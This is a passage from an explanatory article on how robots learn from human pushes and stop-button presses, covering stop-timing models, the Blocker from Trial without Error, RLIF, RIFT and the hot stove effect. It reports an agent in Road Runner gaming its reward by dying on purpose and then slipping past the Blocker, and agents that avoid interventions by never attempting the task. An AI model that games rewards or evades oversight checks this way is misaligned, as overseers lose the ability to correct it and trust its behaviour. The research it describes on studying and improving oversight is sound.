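To get the recordings, the researchers asked 12 people to make single corrections to the height of a cup, its angle or its distance from their body. They calculated what *β* would have been if the robot's model had included different subsets of these features. *β* was significantly higher when the model included the feature being corrected. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned something false from them.

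In the main experiment, 12 participants corrected either the height or the angle of a cup held by a robot. In half of the tasks, the robot had a feature for the problem being corrected, and the new rule and the ordinary one performed about equally well. In the other half, the robot using the new rule ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and its weights shifted less along the way. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the new robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

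A robot without a feature for tilt can avoid learning a false lesson about height, but it still can't learn to hold the cup upright. It carries on much as a spring-like robot would, and the person has to correct the cup again next time. So when the robot can't explain a push, it in practice returns to the "unrelated" reading. This is right if an elbow hit the arm, but it's a poor response to someone who cares a great deal about something the designers left out. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell from a low *β* whether a feature is missing or its model of how people push is wrong. They suggest that in some settings it could stop and ask.

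A false explanation can also fit the demonstrations well. In a related experiment, 12 people guided the arm by hand through a whole motion while keeping a cup away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop, but none for the person. From one starting position, its confidence in its explanation of the motions was suitably low. From another, some of the routes that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that people were protecting the laptop. Its confidence was lower when it used all 12 demonstrations together, because other people had taken routes that ignored the laptop.

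Giving the robot more features therefore doesn't solve the problem. Many pushes will have no explanation if the robot has only a few features, but if it has hundreds, almost any push will fit one of them reasonably well. The robot will then need many varied corrections to find out that it has picked the wrong one, and a person who pushes its arm away from the same laptop on the same desk every morning provides little variety.

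### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues have since proposed a kind of correction that supplies some of the missing variety. The robot's motion stays the same, and the person changes the scene around it until the motion is acceptable. In their extended reality system, a virtual arm replays its path and the person can slide a virtual laptop out of the way.

Sliding the laptop, unlike dragging the arm, leaves the arm's movements unchanged. The arm's speed, its posture, and its distance from the table edge or a nearby cup therefore can't explain why the motion has become acceptable. If only the laptop moved, the objection must have had something to do with it.

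One experiment tested this directly by placing a harmless cup next to a laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid. A motion that led the arm away from the laptop also led it away from the cup. Ngui and colleagues trained several models on "traces", short sequences that run from an unacceptable situation to an acceptable one. When the arm moved in the traces, none of the models could single out the laptop, and they all learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood. When the laptop moved instead, one model learned something close to the intended rule.

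The successful model describes a scene by the arm's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop 30 centimetres to the left is equivalent to moving the arm 30 centimetres to the right. Two others, which had to work out such relationships from the raw geometry, marked far too large an area as off limits. However, those two had been the most accurate at ignoring the laptop when the arm carried a closed cup. An older method, designed for traces of arm motion, couldn't connect the preference to the laptop. An edit can remove the ambiguity from the correction, but the robot still needs a suitable way to represent the scene.

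Edits can also express preferences that a push on the arm can't. Suppose a person wants a cup and a laptop on a table to be further apart. Sliding the cup away gives the robot information about that preference, but pushing its empty arm doesn't, because the distance between the objects stays the same. Ngui and colleagues give this as a reason for using edits, although none of their three experiments tests a preference of that kind. A push is the better signal for preferences about the arm's speed or posture, and they present the two as complementary.

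It is too early to say how well this would work in a home. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet run their planned user study, which will examine when people would rather correct the scene than the robot. The purpose of an edit is also clear in a virtual replay but would be unclear in a kitchen, where someone who slides a laptop out from under a moving arm may be protecting it or may just want to use it.

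Ngui and colleagues also plan to use edits that stop at the edge of what the person will accept. If she slides the laptop only until she no longer minds the mug passing, the robot could infer from the laptop's final position how much clearance she wants, and perhaps how much inconvenience that clearance is worth to her. This could help with weights that end up only as large as today's room requires. But if she objected because of a video call, the robot still couldn't tell whether she meant "never" or "not now". To learn that, it would need a feature for calls, and she would need to be able to edit the call out of the scene too.

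## Which moment of the behaviour a stop is about

Pressing stop doesn't show the robot which object or which moment mattered, whereas sliding a laptop out from under the moving arm at least shows which object did. Suppose the arm has just swung the mug round sharply and spilled a few drops, is now passing over a stack of papers, and will reach the laptop in about a second. A person who presses stop may be objecting to the swing, to the arm passing over the papers, or to its approaching the laptop.

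If the robot takes the stop to be about the last thing it did, it will turn more gently next time but still carry the mug over the papers and the laptop. If it takes the stop to be about its present position, it will go round the papers and then cross the laptop. If it takes the stop to be about what was coming, it will avoid the laptop but still cross the papers, even if those were what she was worried about. Jeon and colleagues compare carrying on with standing still, but this doesn't show which interpretation is right, because it treats everything left in the plan as a whole.

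### Stopping ahead of a danger

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people stop a robot because of what they fear it will do next. Their supervisor looks ahead from the robot's current state and adds up the danger she expects, counting distant danger for less. She then presses stop with probability

1 − exp(−*α* × expected discounted danger),

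where exp(*x*) means e^*x*. The discounted danger is the danger now, plus *γ* times the danger one step from now, plus *γ*² times the danger two steps from now, and so on, averaged over the ways the run might go. The number *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and describes how far ahead she looks. The number *α* describes how readily she presses. Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, a poster on the same work, call it her "worriedness".

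If the path contains only one unit of danger, *k* steps ahead, and *α* = 1, the chance of a stop at this moment is 1 − exp(−*γ*^*k*).

| Steps until the danger (*k*) | Chance of a stop if *γ* = 0.8 | Chance of a stop if *γ* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 50 | less than 0.01 | 0.31 |

The supervisor gets this chance at every step, so small probabilities soon add up. On a long approach, there is about a 50% chance that a supervisor with *γ* = 0.8 will have stopped the robot by the time it is nine steps from the danger. With *γ* = 0.98, the probability reaches 50% when the robot is about 210 steps away.

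A robot with the wrong *γ* will therefore look for the danger in the wrong place. If a person with *γ* = 0.98 stops the arm when it has barely left the counter, 210 steps from the laptop, a robot that assumes 0.8 and has no other information about where the danger is will place it about nine steps ahead. The robot will then avoid a harmless stretch of counter and still cross the laptop. If the person instead has *γ* = 0.8 and stops the arm nine steps from the laptop, a robot that assumes 0.98 will place the danger about 210 steps ahead, which may be well past the desk.

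The robot can also misread her silence, since Poletti and colleagues count uninterrupted steps as evidence of safety. Suppose the arm moves from twelve to ten steps away from the laptop without a stop. If *γ* is 0.8, those three silent steps should lower the odds that the laptop is dangerous by about a quarter. A robot that assumes 0.98 will cut the odds to about one-eleventh of their earlier value, and may conclude that the laptop is safe before she has begun to worry.

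Stops on several routes would help the robot locate the danger, because the danger lies ahead of every stop and most harmless places don't. But more stops won't help it tell whether the person is very worried or the danger is serious, because the formula contains only the product of *α* and the danger. Someone twice as worried presses equally often when the danger is half as great. If the robot guesses *α* too low, it will overestimate every danger.

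### A simulation and a survey

Poletti and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, a simulated environment for research on safe learning. An agent moved around a flat area with one goal and five fixed hazards. They first trained it to reach the goal as fast as possible, without telling it to avoid the hazards. A simulated supervisor with *α* = 1 and *γ* = 0.8 then gave it ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 rounds. The agent used Bayes' rule to estimate which features of its surroundings were dangerous, and adjusted its policy.

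Over ten test runs of 10,000 steps each, this agent collected on average about five times as much reward as the best of three agents trained only to reach the goal. It also ran into hazards less often. The simulation started over whenever an agent hit a hazard, so the less careful agents probably earned less because they kept losing their progress. A kitchen robot that takes a longer route to avoid a laptop doesn't get this benefit.

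The supervisor's stops also came from the same formula that the agent used to interpret them, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn from such stops. The evidence on whether people stop robots this way comes from a survey of 100 volunteers. They watched nine videos, each showing 5,000 steps of an agent that hadn't learned to avoid hazards. The goal and hazards stayed in the same places, the starting point varied, and the agent hit at most one hazard per video. For each video, the volunteers said whether they would have stopped the agent and, if so, at which step.

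Poletti and colleagues compared the volunteers' answers for four of the videos with the formula's predictions, with *α* fixed at 1 and *γ* set to 0.98, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.7. At least one predicted time was close to the median answer in every video except the second. This is a fairly lenient test, because the formula had four chances to be right for each video, while a real robot would have to choose *γ* before the stop.

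The failure in the second video may have many causes. Participants in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress, and an agent that wanders about without hitting anything might provoke the same impatience, which the formula does not account for.

### Assuming that every stop is about danger

The formula assumes that the chance of a stop is exactly zero when there is no danger ahead, which is a stronger assumption than its use of *γ* suggests. The robot must therefore attribute every stop to danger somewhere on its path, even if the person pressed the button by accident or to answer the door. If the person stopped the arm because it had just spilled coffee, the robot will still attribute the stop to what it was about to do.

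The model also cannot represent a stop that means "not now", because danger in it depends only on the robot's state and action, not on the time. If a person stops the arm because she is on a video call, the robot will learn that some part of its route is dangerous and will still treat it as dangerous after the call ends. Including whether she is on a call in the robot's description of its state would fix only that case.

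The robot in Poletti and colleagues' work subtracts the estimated danger from the reward, although they call what it learns a constraint. This penalty lasts too long to mean "not now", and it isn't a strict "never" because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

### Fear of something the robot wasn't going to do

The supervisor in this model forecasts what the robot will do from her belief about its policy, which can be wrong. Suppose the arm was going to turn away from the laptop at the last moment. A supervisor who has never seen it do that will probably press stop before it turns. If the robot then looks for the fault in its actual plan, it will find only the detour, and may learn to avoid it even though she wanted the robot to take it.

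Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include the person's expectation in their model of when people take over. A person compares the action she would take with the one she expects from the robot, and intervenes with probability

Φ(value of her action − expected value of the robot's action − effort).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns −1 into 16%, 0 into 50% and 2 into 98%. In an invented example, intervening takes 1 unit of effort, and steering round the laptop is worth 3 units more than crossing it. If she expects the arm to cross, intervening is worth 3 − 1 = 2, and she does it 98% of the time. If she knows that the arm will turn, intervening gains her nothing and still takes effort, so it is worth 0 − 1 = −1, and she does it 16% of the time.

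Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network to represent what the person expects and another to represent how the robot should act. Both learn from the steps where the person intervened and the steps where she didn't. In four simulated tasks, with only 15 practice runs each, their robots did at least as well as those trained with five other methods. But as with Safety Gym, the simulated people intervened according to the model being tested.

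*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) proposes a related theory, in which supervisors mentally simulate the robot's motion and intervene when it seems about to leave a set of states they consider safe. On this theory, the robot is still in a safe state when the person stops it, and the stop is evidence about where the boundary lies. A robot that marks the position where it was stopped as forbidden will therefore make the safe set a little too small each time.

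### Choosing the best moment to stop

In the model from Ghosal and colleagues, where the person picks a stopping point along a visible plan, there is no worriedness and no discounting. Each possible stopping time *t*, including the end of the path, has the probability

e^(*β* × reward up to *t*) / (sum of e^(*β* × reward up to *k*) over every possible stopping time *k*),

where *β* is the rationality coefficient, as before. A perfectly reliable person stops at the point where the running total of reward is highest. So her choice tells the robot about the steps after the stop as well as those before it, because any stretch that begins there must be worth nothing or less.

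In an invented example, the arm's path has eight steps. The first five bring the mug closer to the desk and are worth 1 each, the next two cross the laptop and are worth −4 each, and the last delivers the coffee and is worth 2. The running total peaks at 5, just before the laptop. With *β* = 1, the person stops the arm there 63% of the time, one step earlier 23% of the time and two steps earlier 8% of the time. She lets it finish less than 1% of the time.

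In this model, stopping early is a mistake, because the supervisor has no reason to give up a harmless step of progress. The supervisor imagined by Poletti and colleagues, by contrast, stops well before the laptop because she is already thinking about the danger. If a cautious person stops the arm three steps before the laptop, this model's robot will take the stop as evidence that those three steps weren't worth taking. Both robots look for the reason for a stop in the steps ahead, but only the one in Poletti and colleagues' model expects a gap between the stop and the danger.

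Stopping late has a worse effect, because a delay of a single step can make the robot learn the opposite of what the person meant. A stop just before the laptop is about seven times as likely to come from the person in the example as from someone who doesn't mind the laptop at all, for whom the two crossing steps are worth 0. One step later, when the mug is already over the laptop, a stop is about eight times as likely to come from the person who doesn't mind.

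Delays are normal because people need time to notice a problem and press a button. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, simulated a person who told an agent in a maze whether each move had brought it closer to the goal. When the feedback was immediate, an agent that applied each piece of feedback to its latest move learned faster than an agent without feedback. It lost that advantage when the feedback arrived on time 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time.

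The usual remedy is to spread the feedback over the last few steps. The method that Arakawa and colleagues recommend does this and also learns from the maze's own rewards. It worked well even though it assumed that all three delays were equally likely. Spreading negative feedback penalises some steps that were not at fault, and these errors are easier to correct when a person comments on hundreds of moves than when she presses stop once a week.

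### Extending an intervention into the future

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) deals with the person's forecast more directly, by showing her one. The system predicts where a simulated car or robot arm will be over the next ten steps, about one second, if it keeps repeating its current action. It draws this path on the screen, and the person takes over if she sees trouble coming. Her decision is then at least based on the same forecast that the system uses.

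When the human takes over, the robot records that it should have taken the human's action instead of its own. It also records the same correction for the next *L* predicted states. Cai and colleagues do this because an early takeover happens while the robot is still somewhere safe. If the robot learned only about that place, it wouldn't learn what to do closer to the danger.

Suppose the mug will be above the laptop from the third predicted step to the sixth, and the person steers the arm left. With *L* = 2, the robot learns to steer left over the open desk but not over the laptop. With *L* = 6, it learns to steer left all the way across the laptop. With *L* = 10, it also learns to steer left for four steps beyond the laptop, where going straight would be fine and turning left might knock over a lamp.

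Cai and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the gap between the robot's performance and the person's is at most of the order of

√(training error + labelling error) + coverage error.

The coverage error measures how far the states in the robot's training data differ from the states it actually visits, and it falls as *L* grows. The labelling error measures how far the copied corrections differ from what the person would do in those states, and it rises with *L*. An intermediate *L* therefore works best, and its value depends on the task. In a driving simulator, the robot's success rate rose as *L* went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. Four steps is less than half a second of driving. For a task in which an arm fitted a metal ring over a peg, the researchers used six steps.

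With a human supervisor, the car reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps. The best rival method reached it in 46%, and the human driver in 95%. The person had control for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% under that rival method. In tests where a trained neural network replaced the person, the researchers also added errors to the predicted states. The method still beat its rivals at driving and wiping a table with errors of up to 25%, and at the ring task with errors of up to 12.5%.

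All these results come from simulations. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best correction, but the people in *Q-OIL* clearly didn't. A bare stop also gives the robot no correction to copy. In another test with the neural network as supervisor, replacing the corrections in the predicted states with random actions lowered the success rate from 81% to 45%. A robot could still apply a bare stop to the next few predicted steps, but it would learn only what to avoid there, and the method would probably lose much of its advantage.

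### Comparing stopped and unstopped runs

A robot that has made many runs can look for what the bad ones have in common, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how far from the stop the trouble lies. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) does this with labels that mark only whether a run, or the first part of a run, was acceptable. The robot isn't told what the rule is or how much it may bend the rule.

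Their system gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and the product of these numbers is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. If four steps receive 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.97 (invented figures), the product is about 0.28, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. The system learns the numbers by making the products match the labels. A step that occurs often in acceptable runs gets a number near 1, even if it sometimes occurs in a bad one. If the arm passes over the papers on every trip and people object only when it goes on to the laptop, passing over the papers gets a number near 1.

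Low and colleagues tested the system on 12 simulated tasks in which a run became unacceptable once a hidden cost passed a limit. The system had no access to the cost or the limit, but the blame it assigned typically peaked near the step where the cost crossed the limit. Agents that used this blame to improve their behaviour kept their average cost under the limit in all 12 tasks. They needed between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs, though in a separate test 1,000 were enough. A household robot that makes ten trips a day would take more than three months to collect 1,000.

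In a small study, a human annotator watched a simulated running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs, agents trained with this method stayed upright in 66.7% of test runs, compared with 50.0% and 33.3% for two other methods. The results varied a lot between repetitions, so the ranking isn't very reliable.

The labels in most of the tests also contained some information about timing. If a run is acceptable after 20 steps and unacceptable after 40, the trouble must have started between those steps. When each run got only one label, at its end, average costs went over the limit in two of four tasks, even with 5,000 runs. Wrong labels, such as an accidental stop would produce, caused trouble in one of four tasks when they made up 5% of all labels. In that task, which used a simulated hopping robot, the average cost rose from 18 to about 34, against a limit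 of 25.

Low and colleagues assume that a run that becomes unacceptable stays unacceptable, which fits a case like spilled coffee. They also need the person to apply a reasonably consistent rule across runs, and acknowledge that shifting standards may require further methods. A stop that means "not now" reflects a shifting standard unless the robot can perceive what has changed. If a person stops the arm during a call on Monday and lets it take the same path on Tuesday, the robot has two contradictory labels for what looks like the same trip.

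Timing is also a problem when this method is used with stops. The method can attribute a stop only to steps the robot has already taken, but a worried person stops the arm before it reaches the laptop. The robot would therefore have to attribute the stop to an earlier step, such as the turn towards the desk. Avoiding that turn would keep the mug away from the laptop, but the robot may need that turn to deliver the coffee.

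## What happens when every stop is treated as something to avoid

Some learning methods train a robot mainly or only to avoid whatever makes people step in. They treat a stop as something close to "never do this," and they work well under conditions that a kitchen may not meet.

### Blocking catastrophes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a video game without making a single serious mistake. Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, so an agent learns to avoid a harmful action only after taking it or a similar one. In their scheme, a person watches every frame. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, she blocks it, substitutes a safe one and gives the agent a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate her decisions and then takes over from her.

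The researchers define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer considers "unacceptable under any circumstances". For example, a car may drive slowly while it is learning, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Reading each block as "never do this" was correct here because the overseer blocked only catastrophic actions. Two of the researchers served as overseers, and the team had decided beforehand what would count as a catastrophe. People press a household robot's stop button without first agreeing on what a press will mean.

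In Pong, the forbidden act was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. After about four hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell fiftyfold but not to zero. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be caught. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples like that to block it.

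Saunders and colleagues deliberately made the Blocker overcautious. It scored each action and blocked those above a threshold, which could start very low and rise until the agent could learn the game. At first, a low threshold blocks many harmless actions. Raising it removes the bans that prevent the agent from learning, but needless bans that don't prevent learning can remain indefinitely.

In another experiment, agents playing Pong and Road Runner received a penalty for causing a catastrophe, but nothing blocked them from causing one. The penalty was larger than any reward they could gain, yet they kept causing catastrophes. Tests in Pong suggested that the agent was forgetting. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it rarely saw the examples that had taught it to, and further training overwrote what it had learned. Its probability of choosing the forbidden action drifted between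 one in a billion and 30%. A large penalty may therefore not be enough when a person means "never", and something outside the learning process may have to enforce the ban.

The Blocker also needs many examples. In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

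An agent that already behaved well might attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, and teaching it the same lesson would then take about 110 days. A useful kitchen robot is more like this agent. It would have to learn a ban from a handful of stops, with little evidence about where the ban should end.

### A penalty for every intervention

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from catastrophes to interventions of any kind. Their method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. It doesn't need a reward for completing the task.

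Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver will learn to brake hard at the last moment, while one trained to avoid interventions will learn to stay out of that situation, because reinforcement learning assigns part of the penalty to the earlier actions that led to it.

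The method therefore assumes only that the person is more likely to intervene when the robot is choosing badly, not that her corrections are good. This assumption is much weaker than the one in *Trial without Error*, since an intervention can be a response to mere clumsiness. But the robot still learns something close to a prohibition. In the first section, the time a long detour would take could outweigh the penalty for crossing the laptop. Here the robot gains nothing by saving time or delivering coffee, so only the risk of other interventions can outweigh the −1. Its best option is to avoid interventions altogether, if it can find a way.

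In simulations, RLIF often did much better than the supervisor it learned from. One simulated supervisor of a walking robot scored only about 20 on a scale where a good controller scores 100. A robot that imitated the supervisor's corrections scored 12, and one trained with RLIF scored 103. The supervisor controlled the robot poorly but judged its actions well, usually intervening when its own action was better than the robot's by more than a set tolerance. When interventions came at random, RLIF scored only 19 with the same supervisor, which shows that most of the information came from the timing of the interventions.

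Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes in total, and to unfold a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds. The supervisor was an expert user, though, and both tasks have an obvious goal.

Their theory gives a reason to expect trouble with more tolerant supervisors. It limits how far the robot can fall short of the best possible policy to

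(shortfall of the person's own standard) + *δε* / (1 − *γ*).

Here *δ* is how much worse than her own choice the robot's action can be before she intervenes, *ε* measures how often the robot's choices differ from hers, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. With *γ* = 0.99, the second term is 100 × *δε*, so if she lets small faults pass, the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. The theory also assumes that she would never intervene if the robot did the task her way.

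Results with ordinary supervisors are less encouraging. RLIF penalises the step just before an intervention, but the people in *Q-OIL* tended to react to a longer stall. In a later experiment, *Q-OIL* tested six learning methods on two simulated tasks with four human supervisors, and RLIF failed to learn within the time available. That isn't conclusive evidence against penalties, because a method without them also failed. The most successful method gave the robot a bonus for the person's corrections and did not penalise what came before them. RLIF is still often used for comparison, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) credits it with removing the need for near-perfect corrections.

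### What avoiding stops leaves open

In *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study stops in which a person presses a button and offers no correction. They argue that a robot usually has to avoid stops to do a task well, but that avoiding them is often not enough.

Suppose the kitchen robot has three options each morning: carry the mug over the laptop, take the detour, or stay at the counter. A policy can mix them, for instance by crossing half the time and taking the detour the other half. We can draw every policy as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three policies that always choose the same option.

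We can describe a policy for a robot with many states and actions by how often the robot takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the policy's occupancy. The occupancies of all possible policies form a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, called the occupancy polytope. The triangle is a very simple occupancy polytope.

The expected number of stops is a weighted sum of how often the robot does each thing, where each weight is the chance that the person stops it. If we plot each policy by how often it does each thing, the possible policies fill a flat-sided solid. The policies that minimise the sum make up a corner, an edge or a whole side of this solid. Mathematicians call any of these a face, and every policy on that face does equally well at avoiding stops.

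| What the person stops | Policies that she never stops |
|---|---|
| Crossing the laptop and staying at the counter | Only the detour (one corner) |
| Crossing the laptop | Any mix of the detour and staying at the counter (one edge) |
| Nothing | Every policy (the whole triangle) |

In the first row, the person stops every departure from the best action. Only one policy avoids all stops, so a robot that learns to avoid them has also learned the task. In the second row, she stops only one bad act, so a robot can also avoid stops by never leaving the counter.

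The second kind of face becomes very large in larger problems. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 situations and has five possible actions in each. If a person forbids one action in one situation, at least four-fifths of all fixed policies are still allowed, and most of them would do nothing useful. A robot trained only to avoid stops has no reason to prefer one of these policies to another, so it may end up with whichever it finds first.

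Most real supervisors are probably closer to the second row than the first. SCOUT's commanders interrupted their robot only about once an hour, and Pronovost and colleagues point out that people often step in to prevent accidents but tolerate a lot of safe but mediocre behaviour.

### The lander that stayed in the air

Pronovost and colleagues used Lunar Lander to demonstrate the problem. In this standard simulation, a spacecraft must fire its engines to land on a pad. They recorded an expert program's flights and looked for conditions that never occurred in them, including one based on vertical speed. A simulated supervisor then stopped the learning craft whenever it entered one of these conditions.

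Craft trained with RLIF's penalty learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. Each rule described only some of the ways a landing can go wrong, and a craft that doesn't try to land avoids them all. Different training runs also produced quite different behaviour, as one would expect if many policies could avoid the stops. In another simulation, a running robot trained the same way bounced up and down while moving slowly forward.

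A falling number of stops can therefore be misleading. Luo and colleagues observed fewer interventions as their robots got better at the task, and took this as a sign that the signal was informative. But the number of stops also falls when a craft no longer tries to land, and it would fall if a robot no longer tried to deliver coffee.

### Staying close to the earlier policy

A robot usually knows something about its task before anyone stops it. It may have learned from demonstrations or practised in a simulation, and its existing policy reflects that experience even if the policy has faults. Pronovost and colleagues use this policy as additional evidence about what the person wants. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), scores each step as

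−(1 if the person stops the robot) − *ω* × (difference from the earlier policy).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two policies. It is zero when both give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number *ω* sets how strongly the robot keeps to its earlier behaviour. Setting *ω* to zero gives RLIF's objective.

For a single decision, the best solution is for the robot to multiply the old probability of each option by e^(−chance of a stop/*ω*) and rescale the results to sum to one. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that the person stops every crossing and nothing else.

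| Option | Earlier policy | After RIFT, *ω* = 0.2 | After RIFT, *ω* = 100 | After RIFT, *ω* = 0.2, if the earlier policy chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the laptop | 50% | 1% | 50% | less than 1% |
| Take the detour | 45% | 89% | 45% | 50% |
| Stay at the counter | 5% | 10% | 5% | 50% |

With *ω* = 0.2, the robot almost stops crossing. The detour is still nine times as likely as staying at the counter, because the stops gave the robot no reason to change that ratio. RIFT therefore comes close to the "not this way" reading, in which the robot drops what the person stopped and otherwise carries on with its job. But if the earlier policy chose at random, there was no useful preference to preserve, and the robot stays at the counter half the time. With *ω* = 100, the robot hardly reacts to the stops.

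In the main lander experiments, the earlier policy imitated an expert and landed successfully about half the time. The supervisor stopped the craft when its action was worse than the best available action by more than a fixed amount. The researchers then made the supervisor slow or unreliable.

| Supervisor | Successful landings with RLIF | Successful landings with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
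| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45% | 99% |
| Needlessly stops about 80% of good flights | 47% | 92% |
| Needlessly stops about 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

The margins of error for RLIF often exceed 15 percentage points, but RIFT is clearly better in every row except the last. Needless stops do more damage than missed ones because each ends a flight early, so the craft learns nothing about what would have come next.

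Pronovost and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this tolerance of late stops, even though a delay of a single step could reverse the lesson in the model from Ghosal and colleagues. A small adjustment to avoid stops should bring the policy closer to the expert's if the supervisor currently stops the robot more often than it would stop the expert. Late stops can still meet this condition, because a craft that made a mistake 32 steps ago is often in a position the expert would never have reached. The craft was also stopped many times, so a few misleading stops mattered less than they would in a kitchen.

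The supervisor's standards can even be stricter than the expert's. In one test, it stopped the craft at vertical speeds that were normal for the expert, so it would also have stopped a typical good landing. RLIF's craft again avoided the ground. RIFT's craft approached the pad more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy, and some circled round for a second attempt when the first failed.

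RIFT depends on the stops and the earlier policy each supplying useful information that the other lacks. Pronovost and colleagues looked for cases where this condition fails:

- An earlier policy trained only to avoid the same stops landed about half the time, but RIFT brought no meaningful improvement over RLIF, because the policy contained nothing that the stops didn't.
- A random earlier policy made the result worse than using no earlier policy at all.
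- With *ω* = 100, the craft stayed close to its earlier policy and did not improve.

Otherwise, any value of *ω* within about a factor of ten of the best one worked well. Random stops shouldn't be expected to help. A supervisor who stopped the craft whenever it was about to succeed would make its performance worse.

RIFT can also preserve faults that the supervisor doesn't stop. Some craft crashed when the supervisor watched only their horizontal motion, because crashing didn't trigger a stop. If the owner of the kitchen robot wants no coffee at all, the robot described in the table will treat her first stop as a request for the detour, so she will have to stop the detour as well.

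Reinforcement learning programs divide experience into runs, and treating a stop as the true end of a run, after which no more reward is possible, can also teach excessive avoidance. Pronovost and colleagues tried this with RIFT while setting the penalty for a stop to zero. The craft should have kept its earlier policy, but it learned to avoid stops above almost everything else, and its success rate collapsed, because the loss of future reward acted as a penalty. Their solution is to end the run but still count the estimated value of the state the robot had reached, as though it could have continued. This resembles the choice between assuming that a stopped arm will stay put for good and assuming that it will wait and then carry on.

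Every supervisor in these experiments was a program, and each craft trained for 2.5 million steps. A household robot will have far fewer stops to learn from, so the success rates don't transfer to it. The geometry still applies, because it doesn't depend on who issues the stop.

### Bans that nobody tests

Even with RIFT, the robot in the example crosses the laptop only 1% of the time after learning from the stops. If the person objected only because she was on a video call, the robot has given up a good route and will rarely try it again, which could have revealed the mistake.

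Organisational researchers call this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used it to offer another explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change, which is that they may be repeating what has worked and so learning little about the options they have dropped. Denrell (2024) writes in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that avoiding options with bad past outcomes produces a biased set of experiences. Someone who underrates an option stays away from it and so doesn't discover the mistake, as they would if they had overrated it and kept choosing it.

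Suppose a robot carries the mug over the laptop on each trip until the number of stops exceeds the number of uninterrupted crossings, and then gives up the route for good. The person objects to each crossing with probability *p*, independently of the others, and presses stop whenever she objects. If *p* is below one half, the route suits her more often than not, but the robot will still eventually abandon it with probability *p*/(1 − *p*), by a standard result about random walks.

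| Share of occasions on which she objects | Chance that the robot eventually gives up the route for good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

The robot always learns when a route is unwelcome, but it often drops a welcome route after a few unlucky early trips. If she objects to 30% of trips, most of this risk comes from the first trip, because one stop then is enough to make the robot give up the route. By the formula from the off-switch discussion, the robot's estimate of the probability that the next trip will be unwanted is two-thirds after that stop. The estimate will still be two-thirds a year later if the robot never takes the route again.

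Trying the route occasionally would reduce the bias but not remove it. Denrell shows that the effect persists even when a learner only chooses an option less often after a bad experience. A robot that overestimates the route after some lucky crossings keeps using it and soon corrects the error, while one that underestimates it after unlucky crossings uses it less and takes longer to correct. At any given time, more robots will therefore be too cautious than too bold. Denrell reports that experiments support the effect in individuals and that psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

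If a robot learns only from stops, the person can't easily correct a mistaken ban. She can halt an arm moving over her laptop, but the button does nothing to an arm standing idle at the counter. If the robot takes a detour around the laptop, she may assume it has a good reason. The absence of stops then looks like approval of the new route and evidence that the ban is working. A push is more useful here because she can drag the arm back over the laptop to show the robot that the route is allowed.

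The Blocker has a worse version of the same weakness. Because a blocked action never happens, nobody sees whether it would have done harm, and the overseer who might have noticed has already retired.

### When needless avoidance is the cheaper mistake

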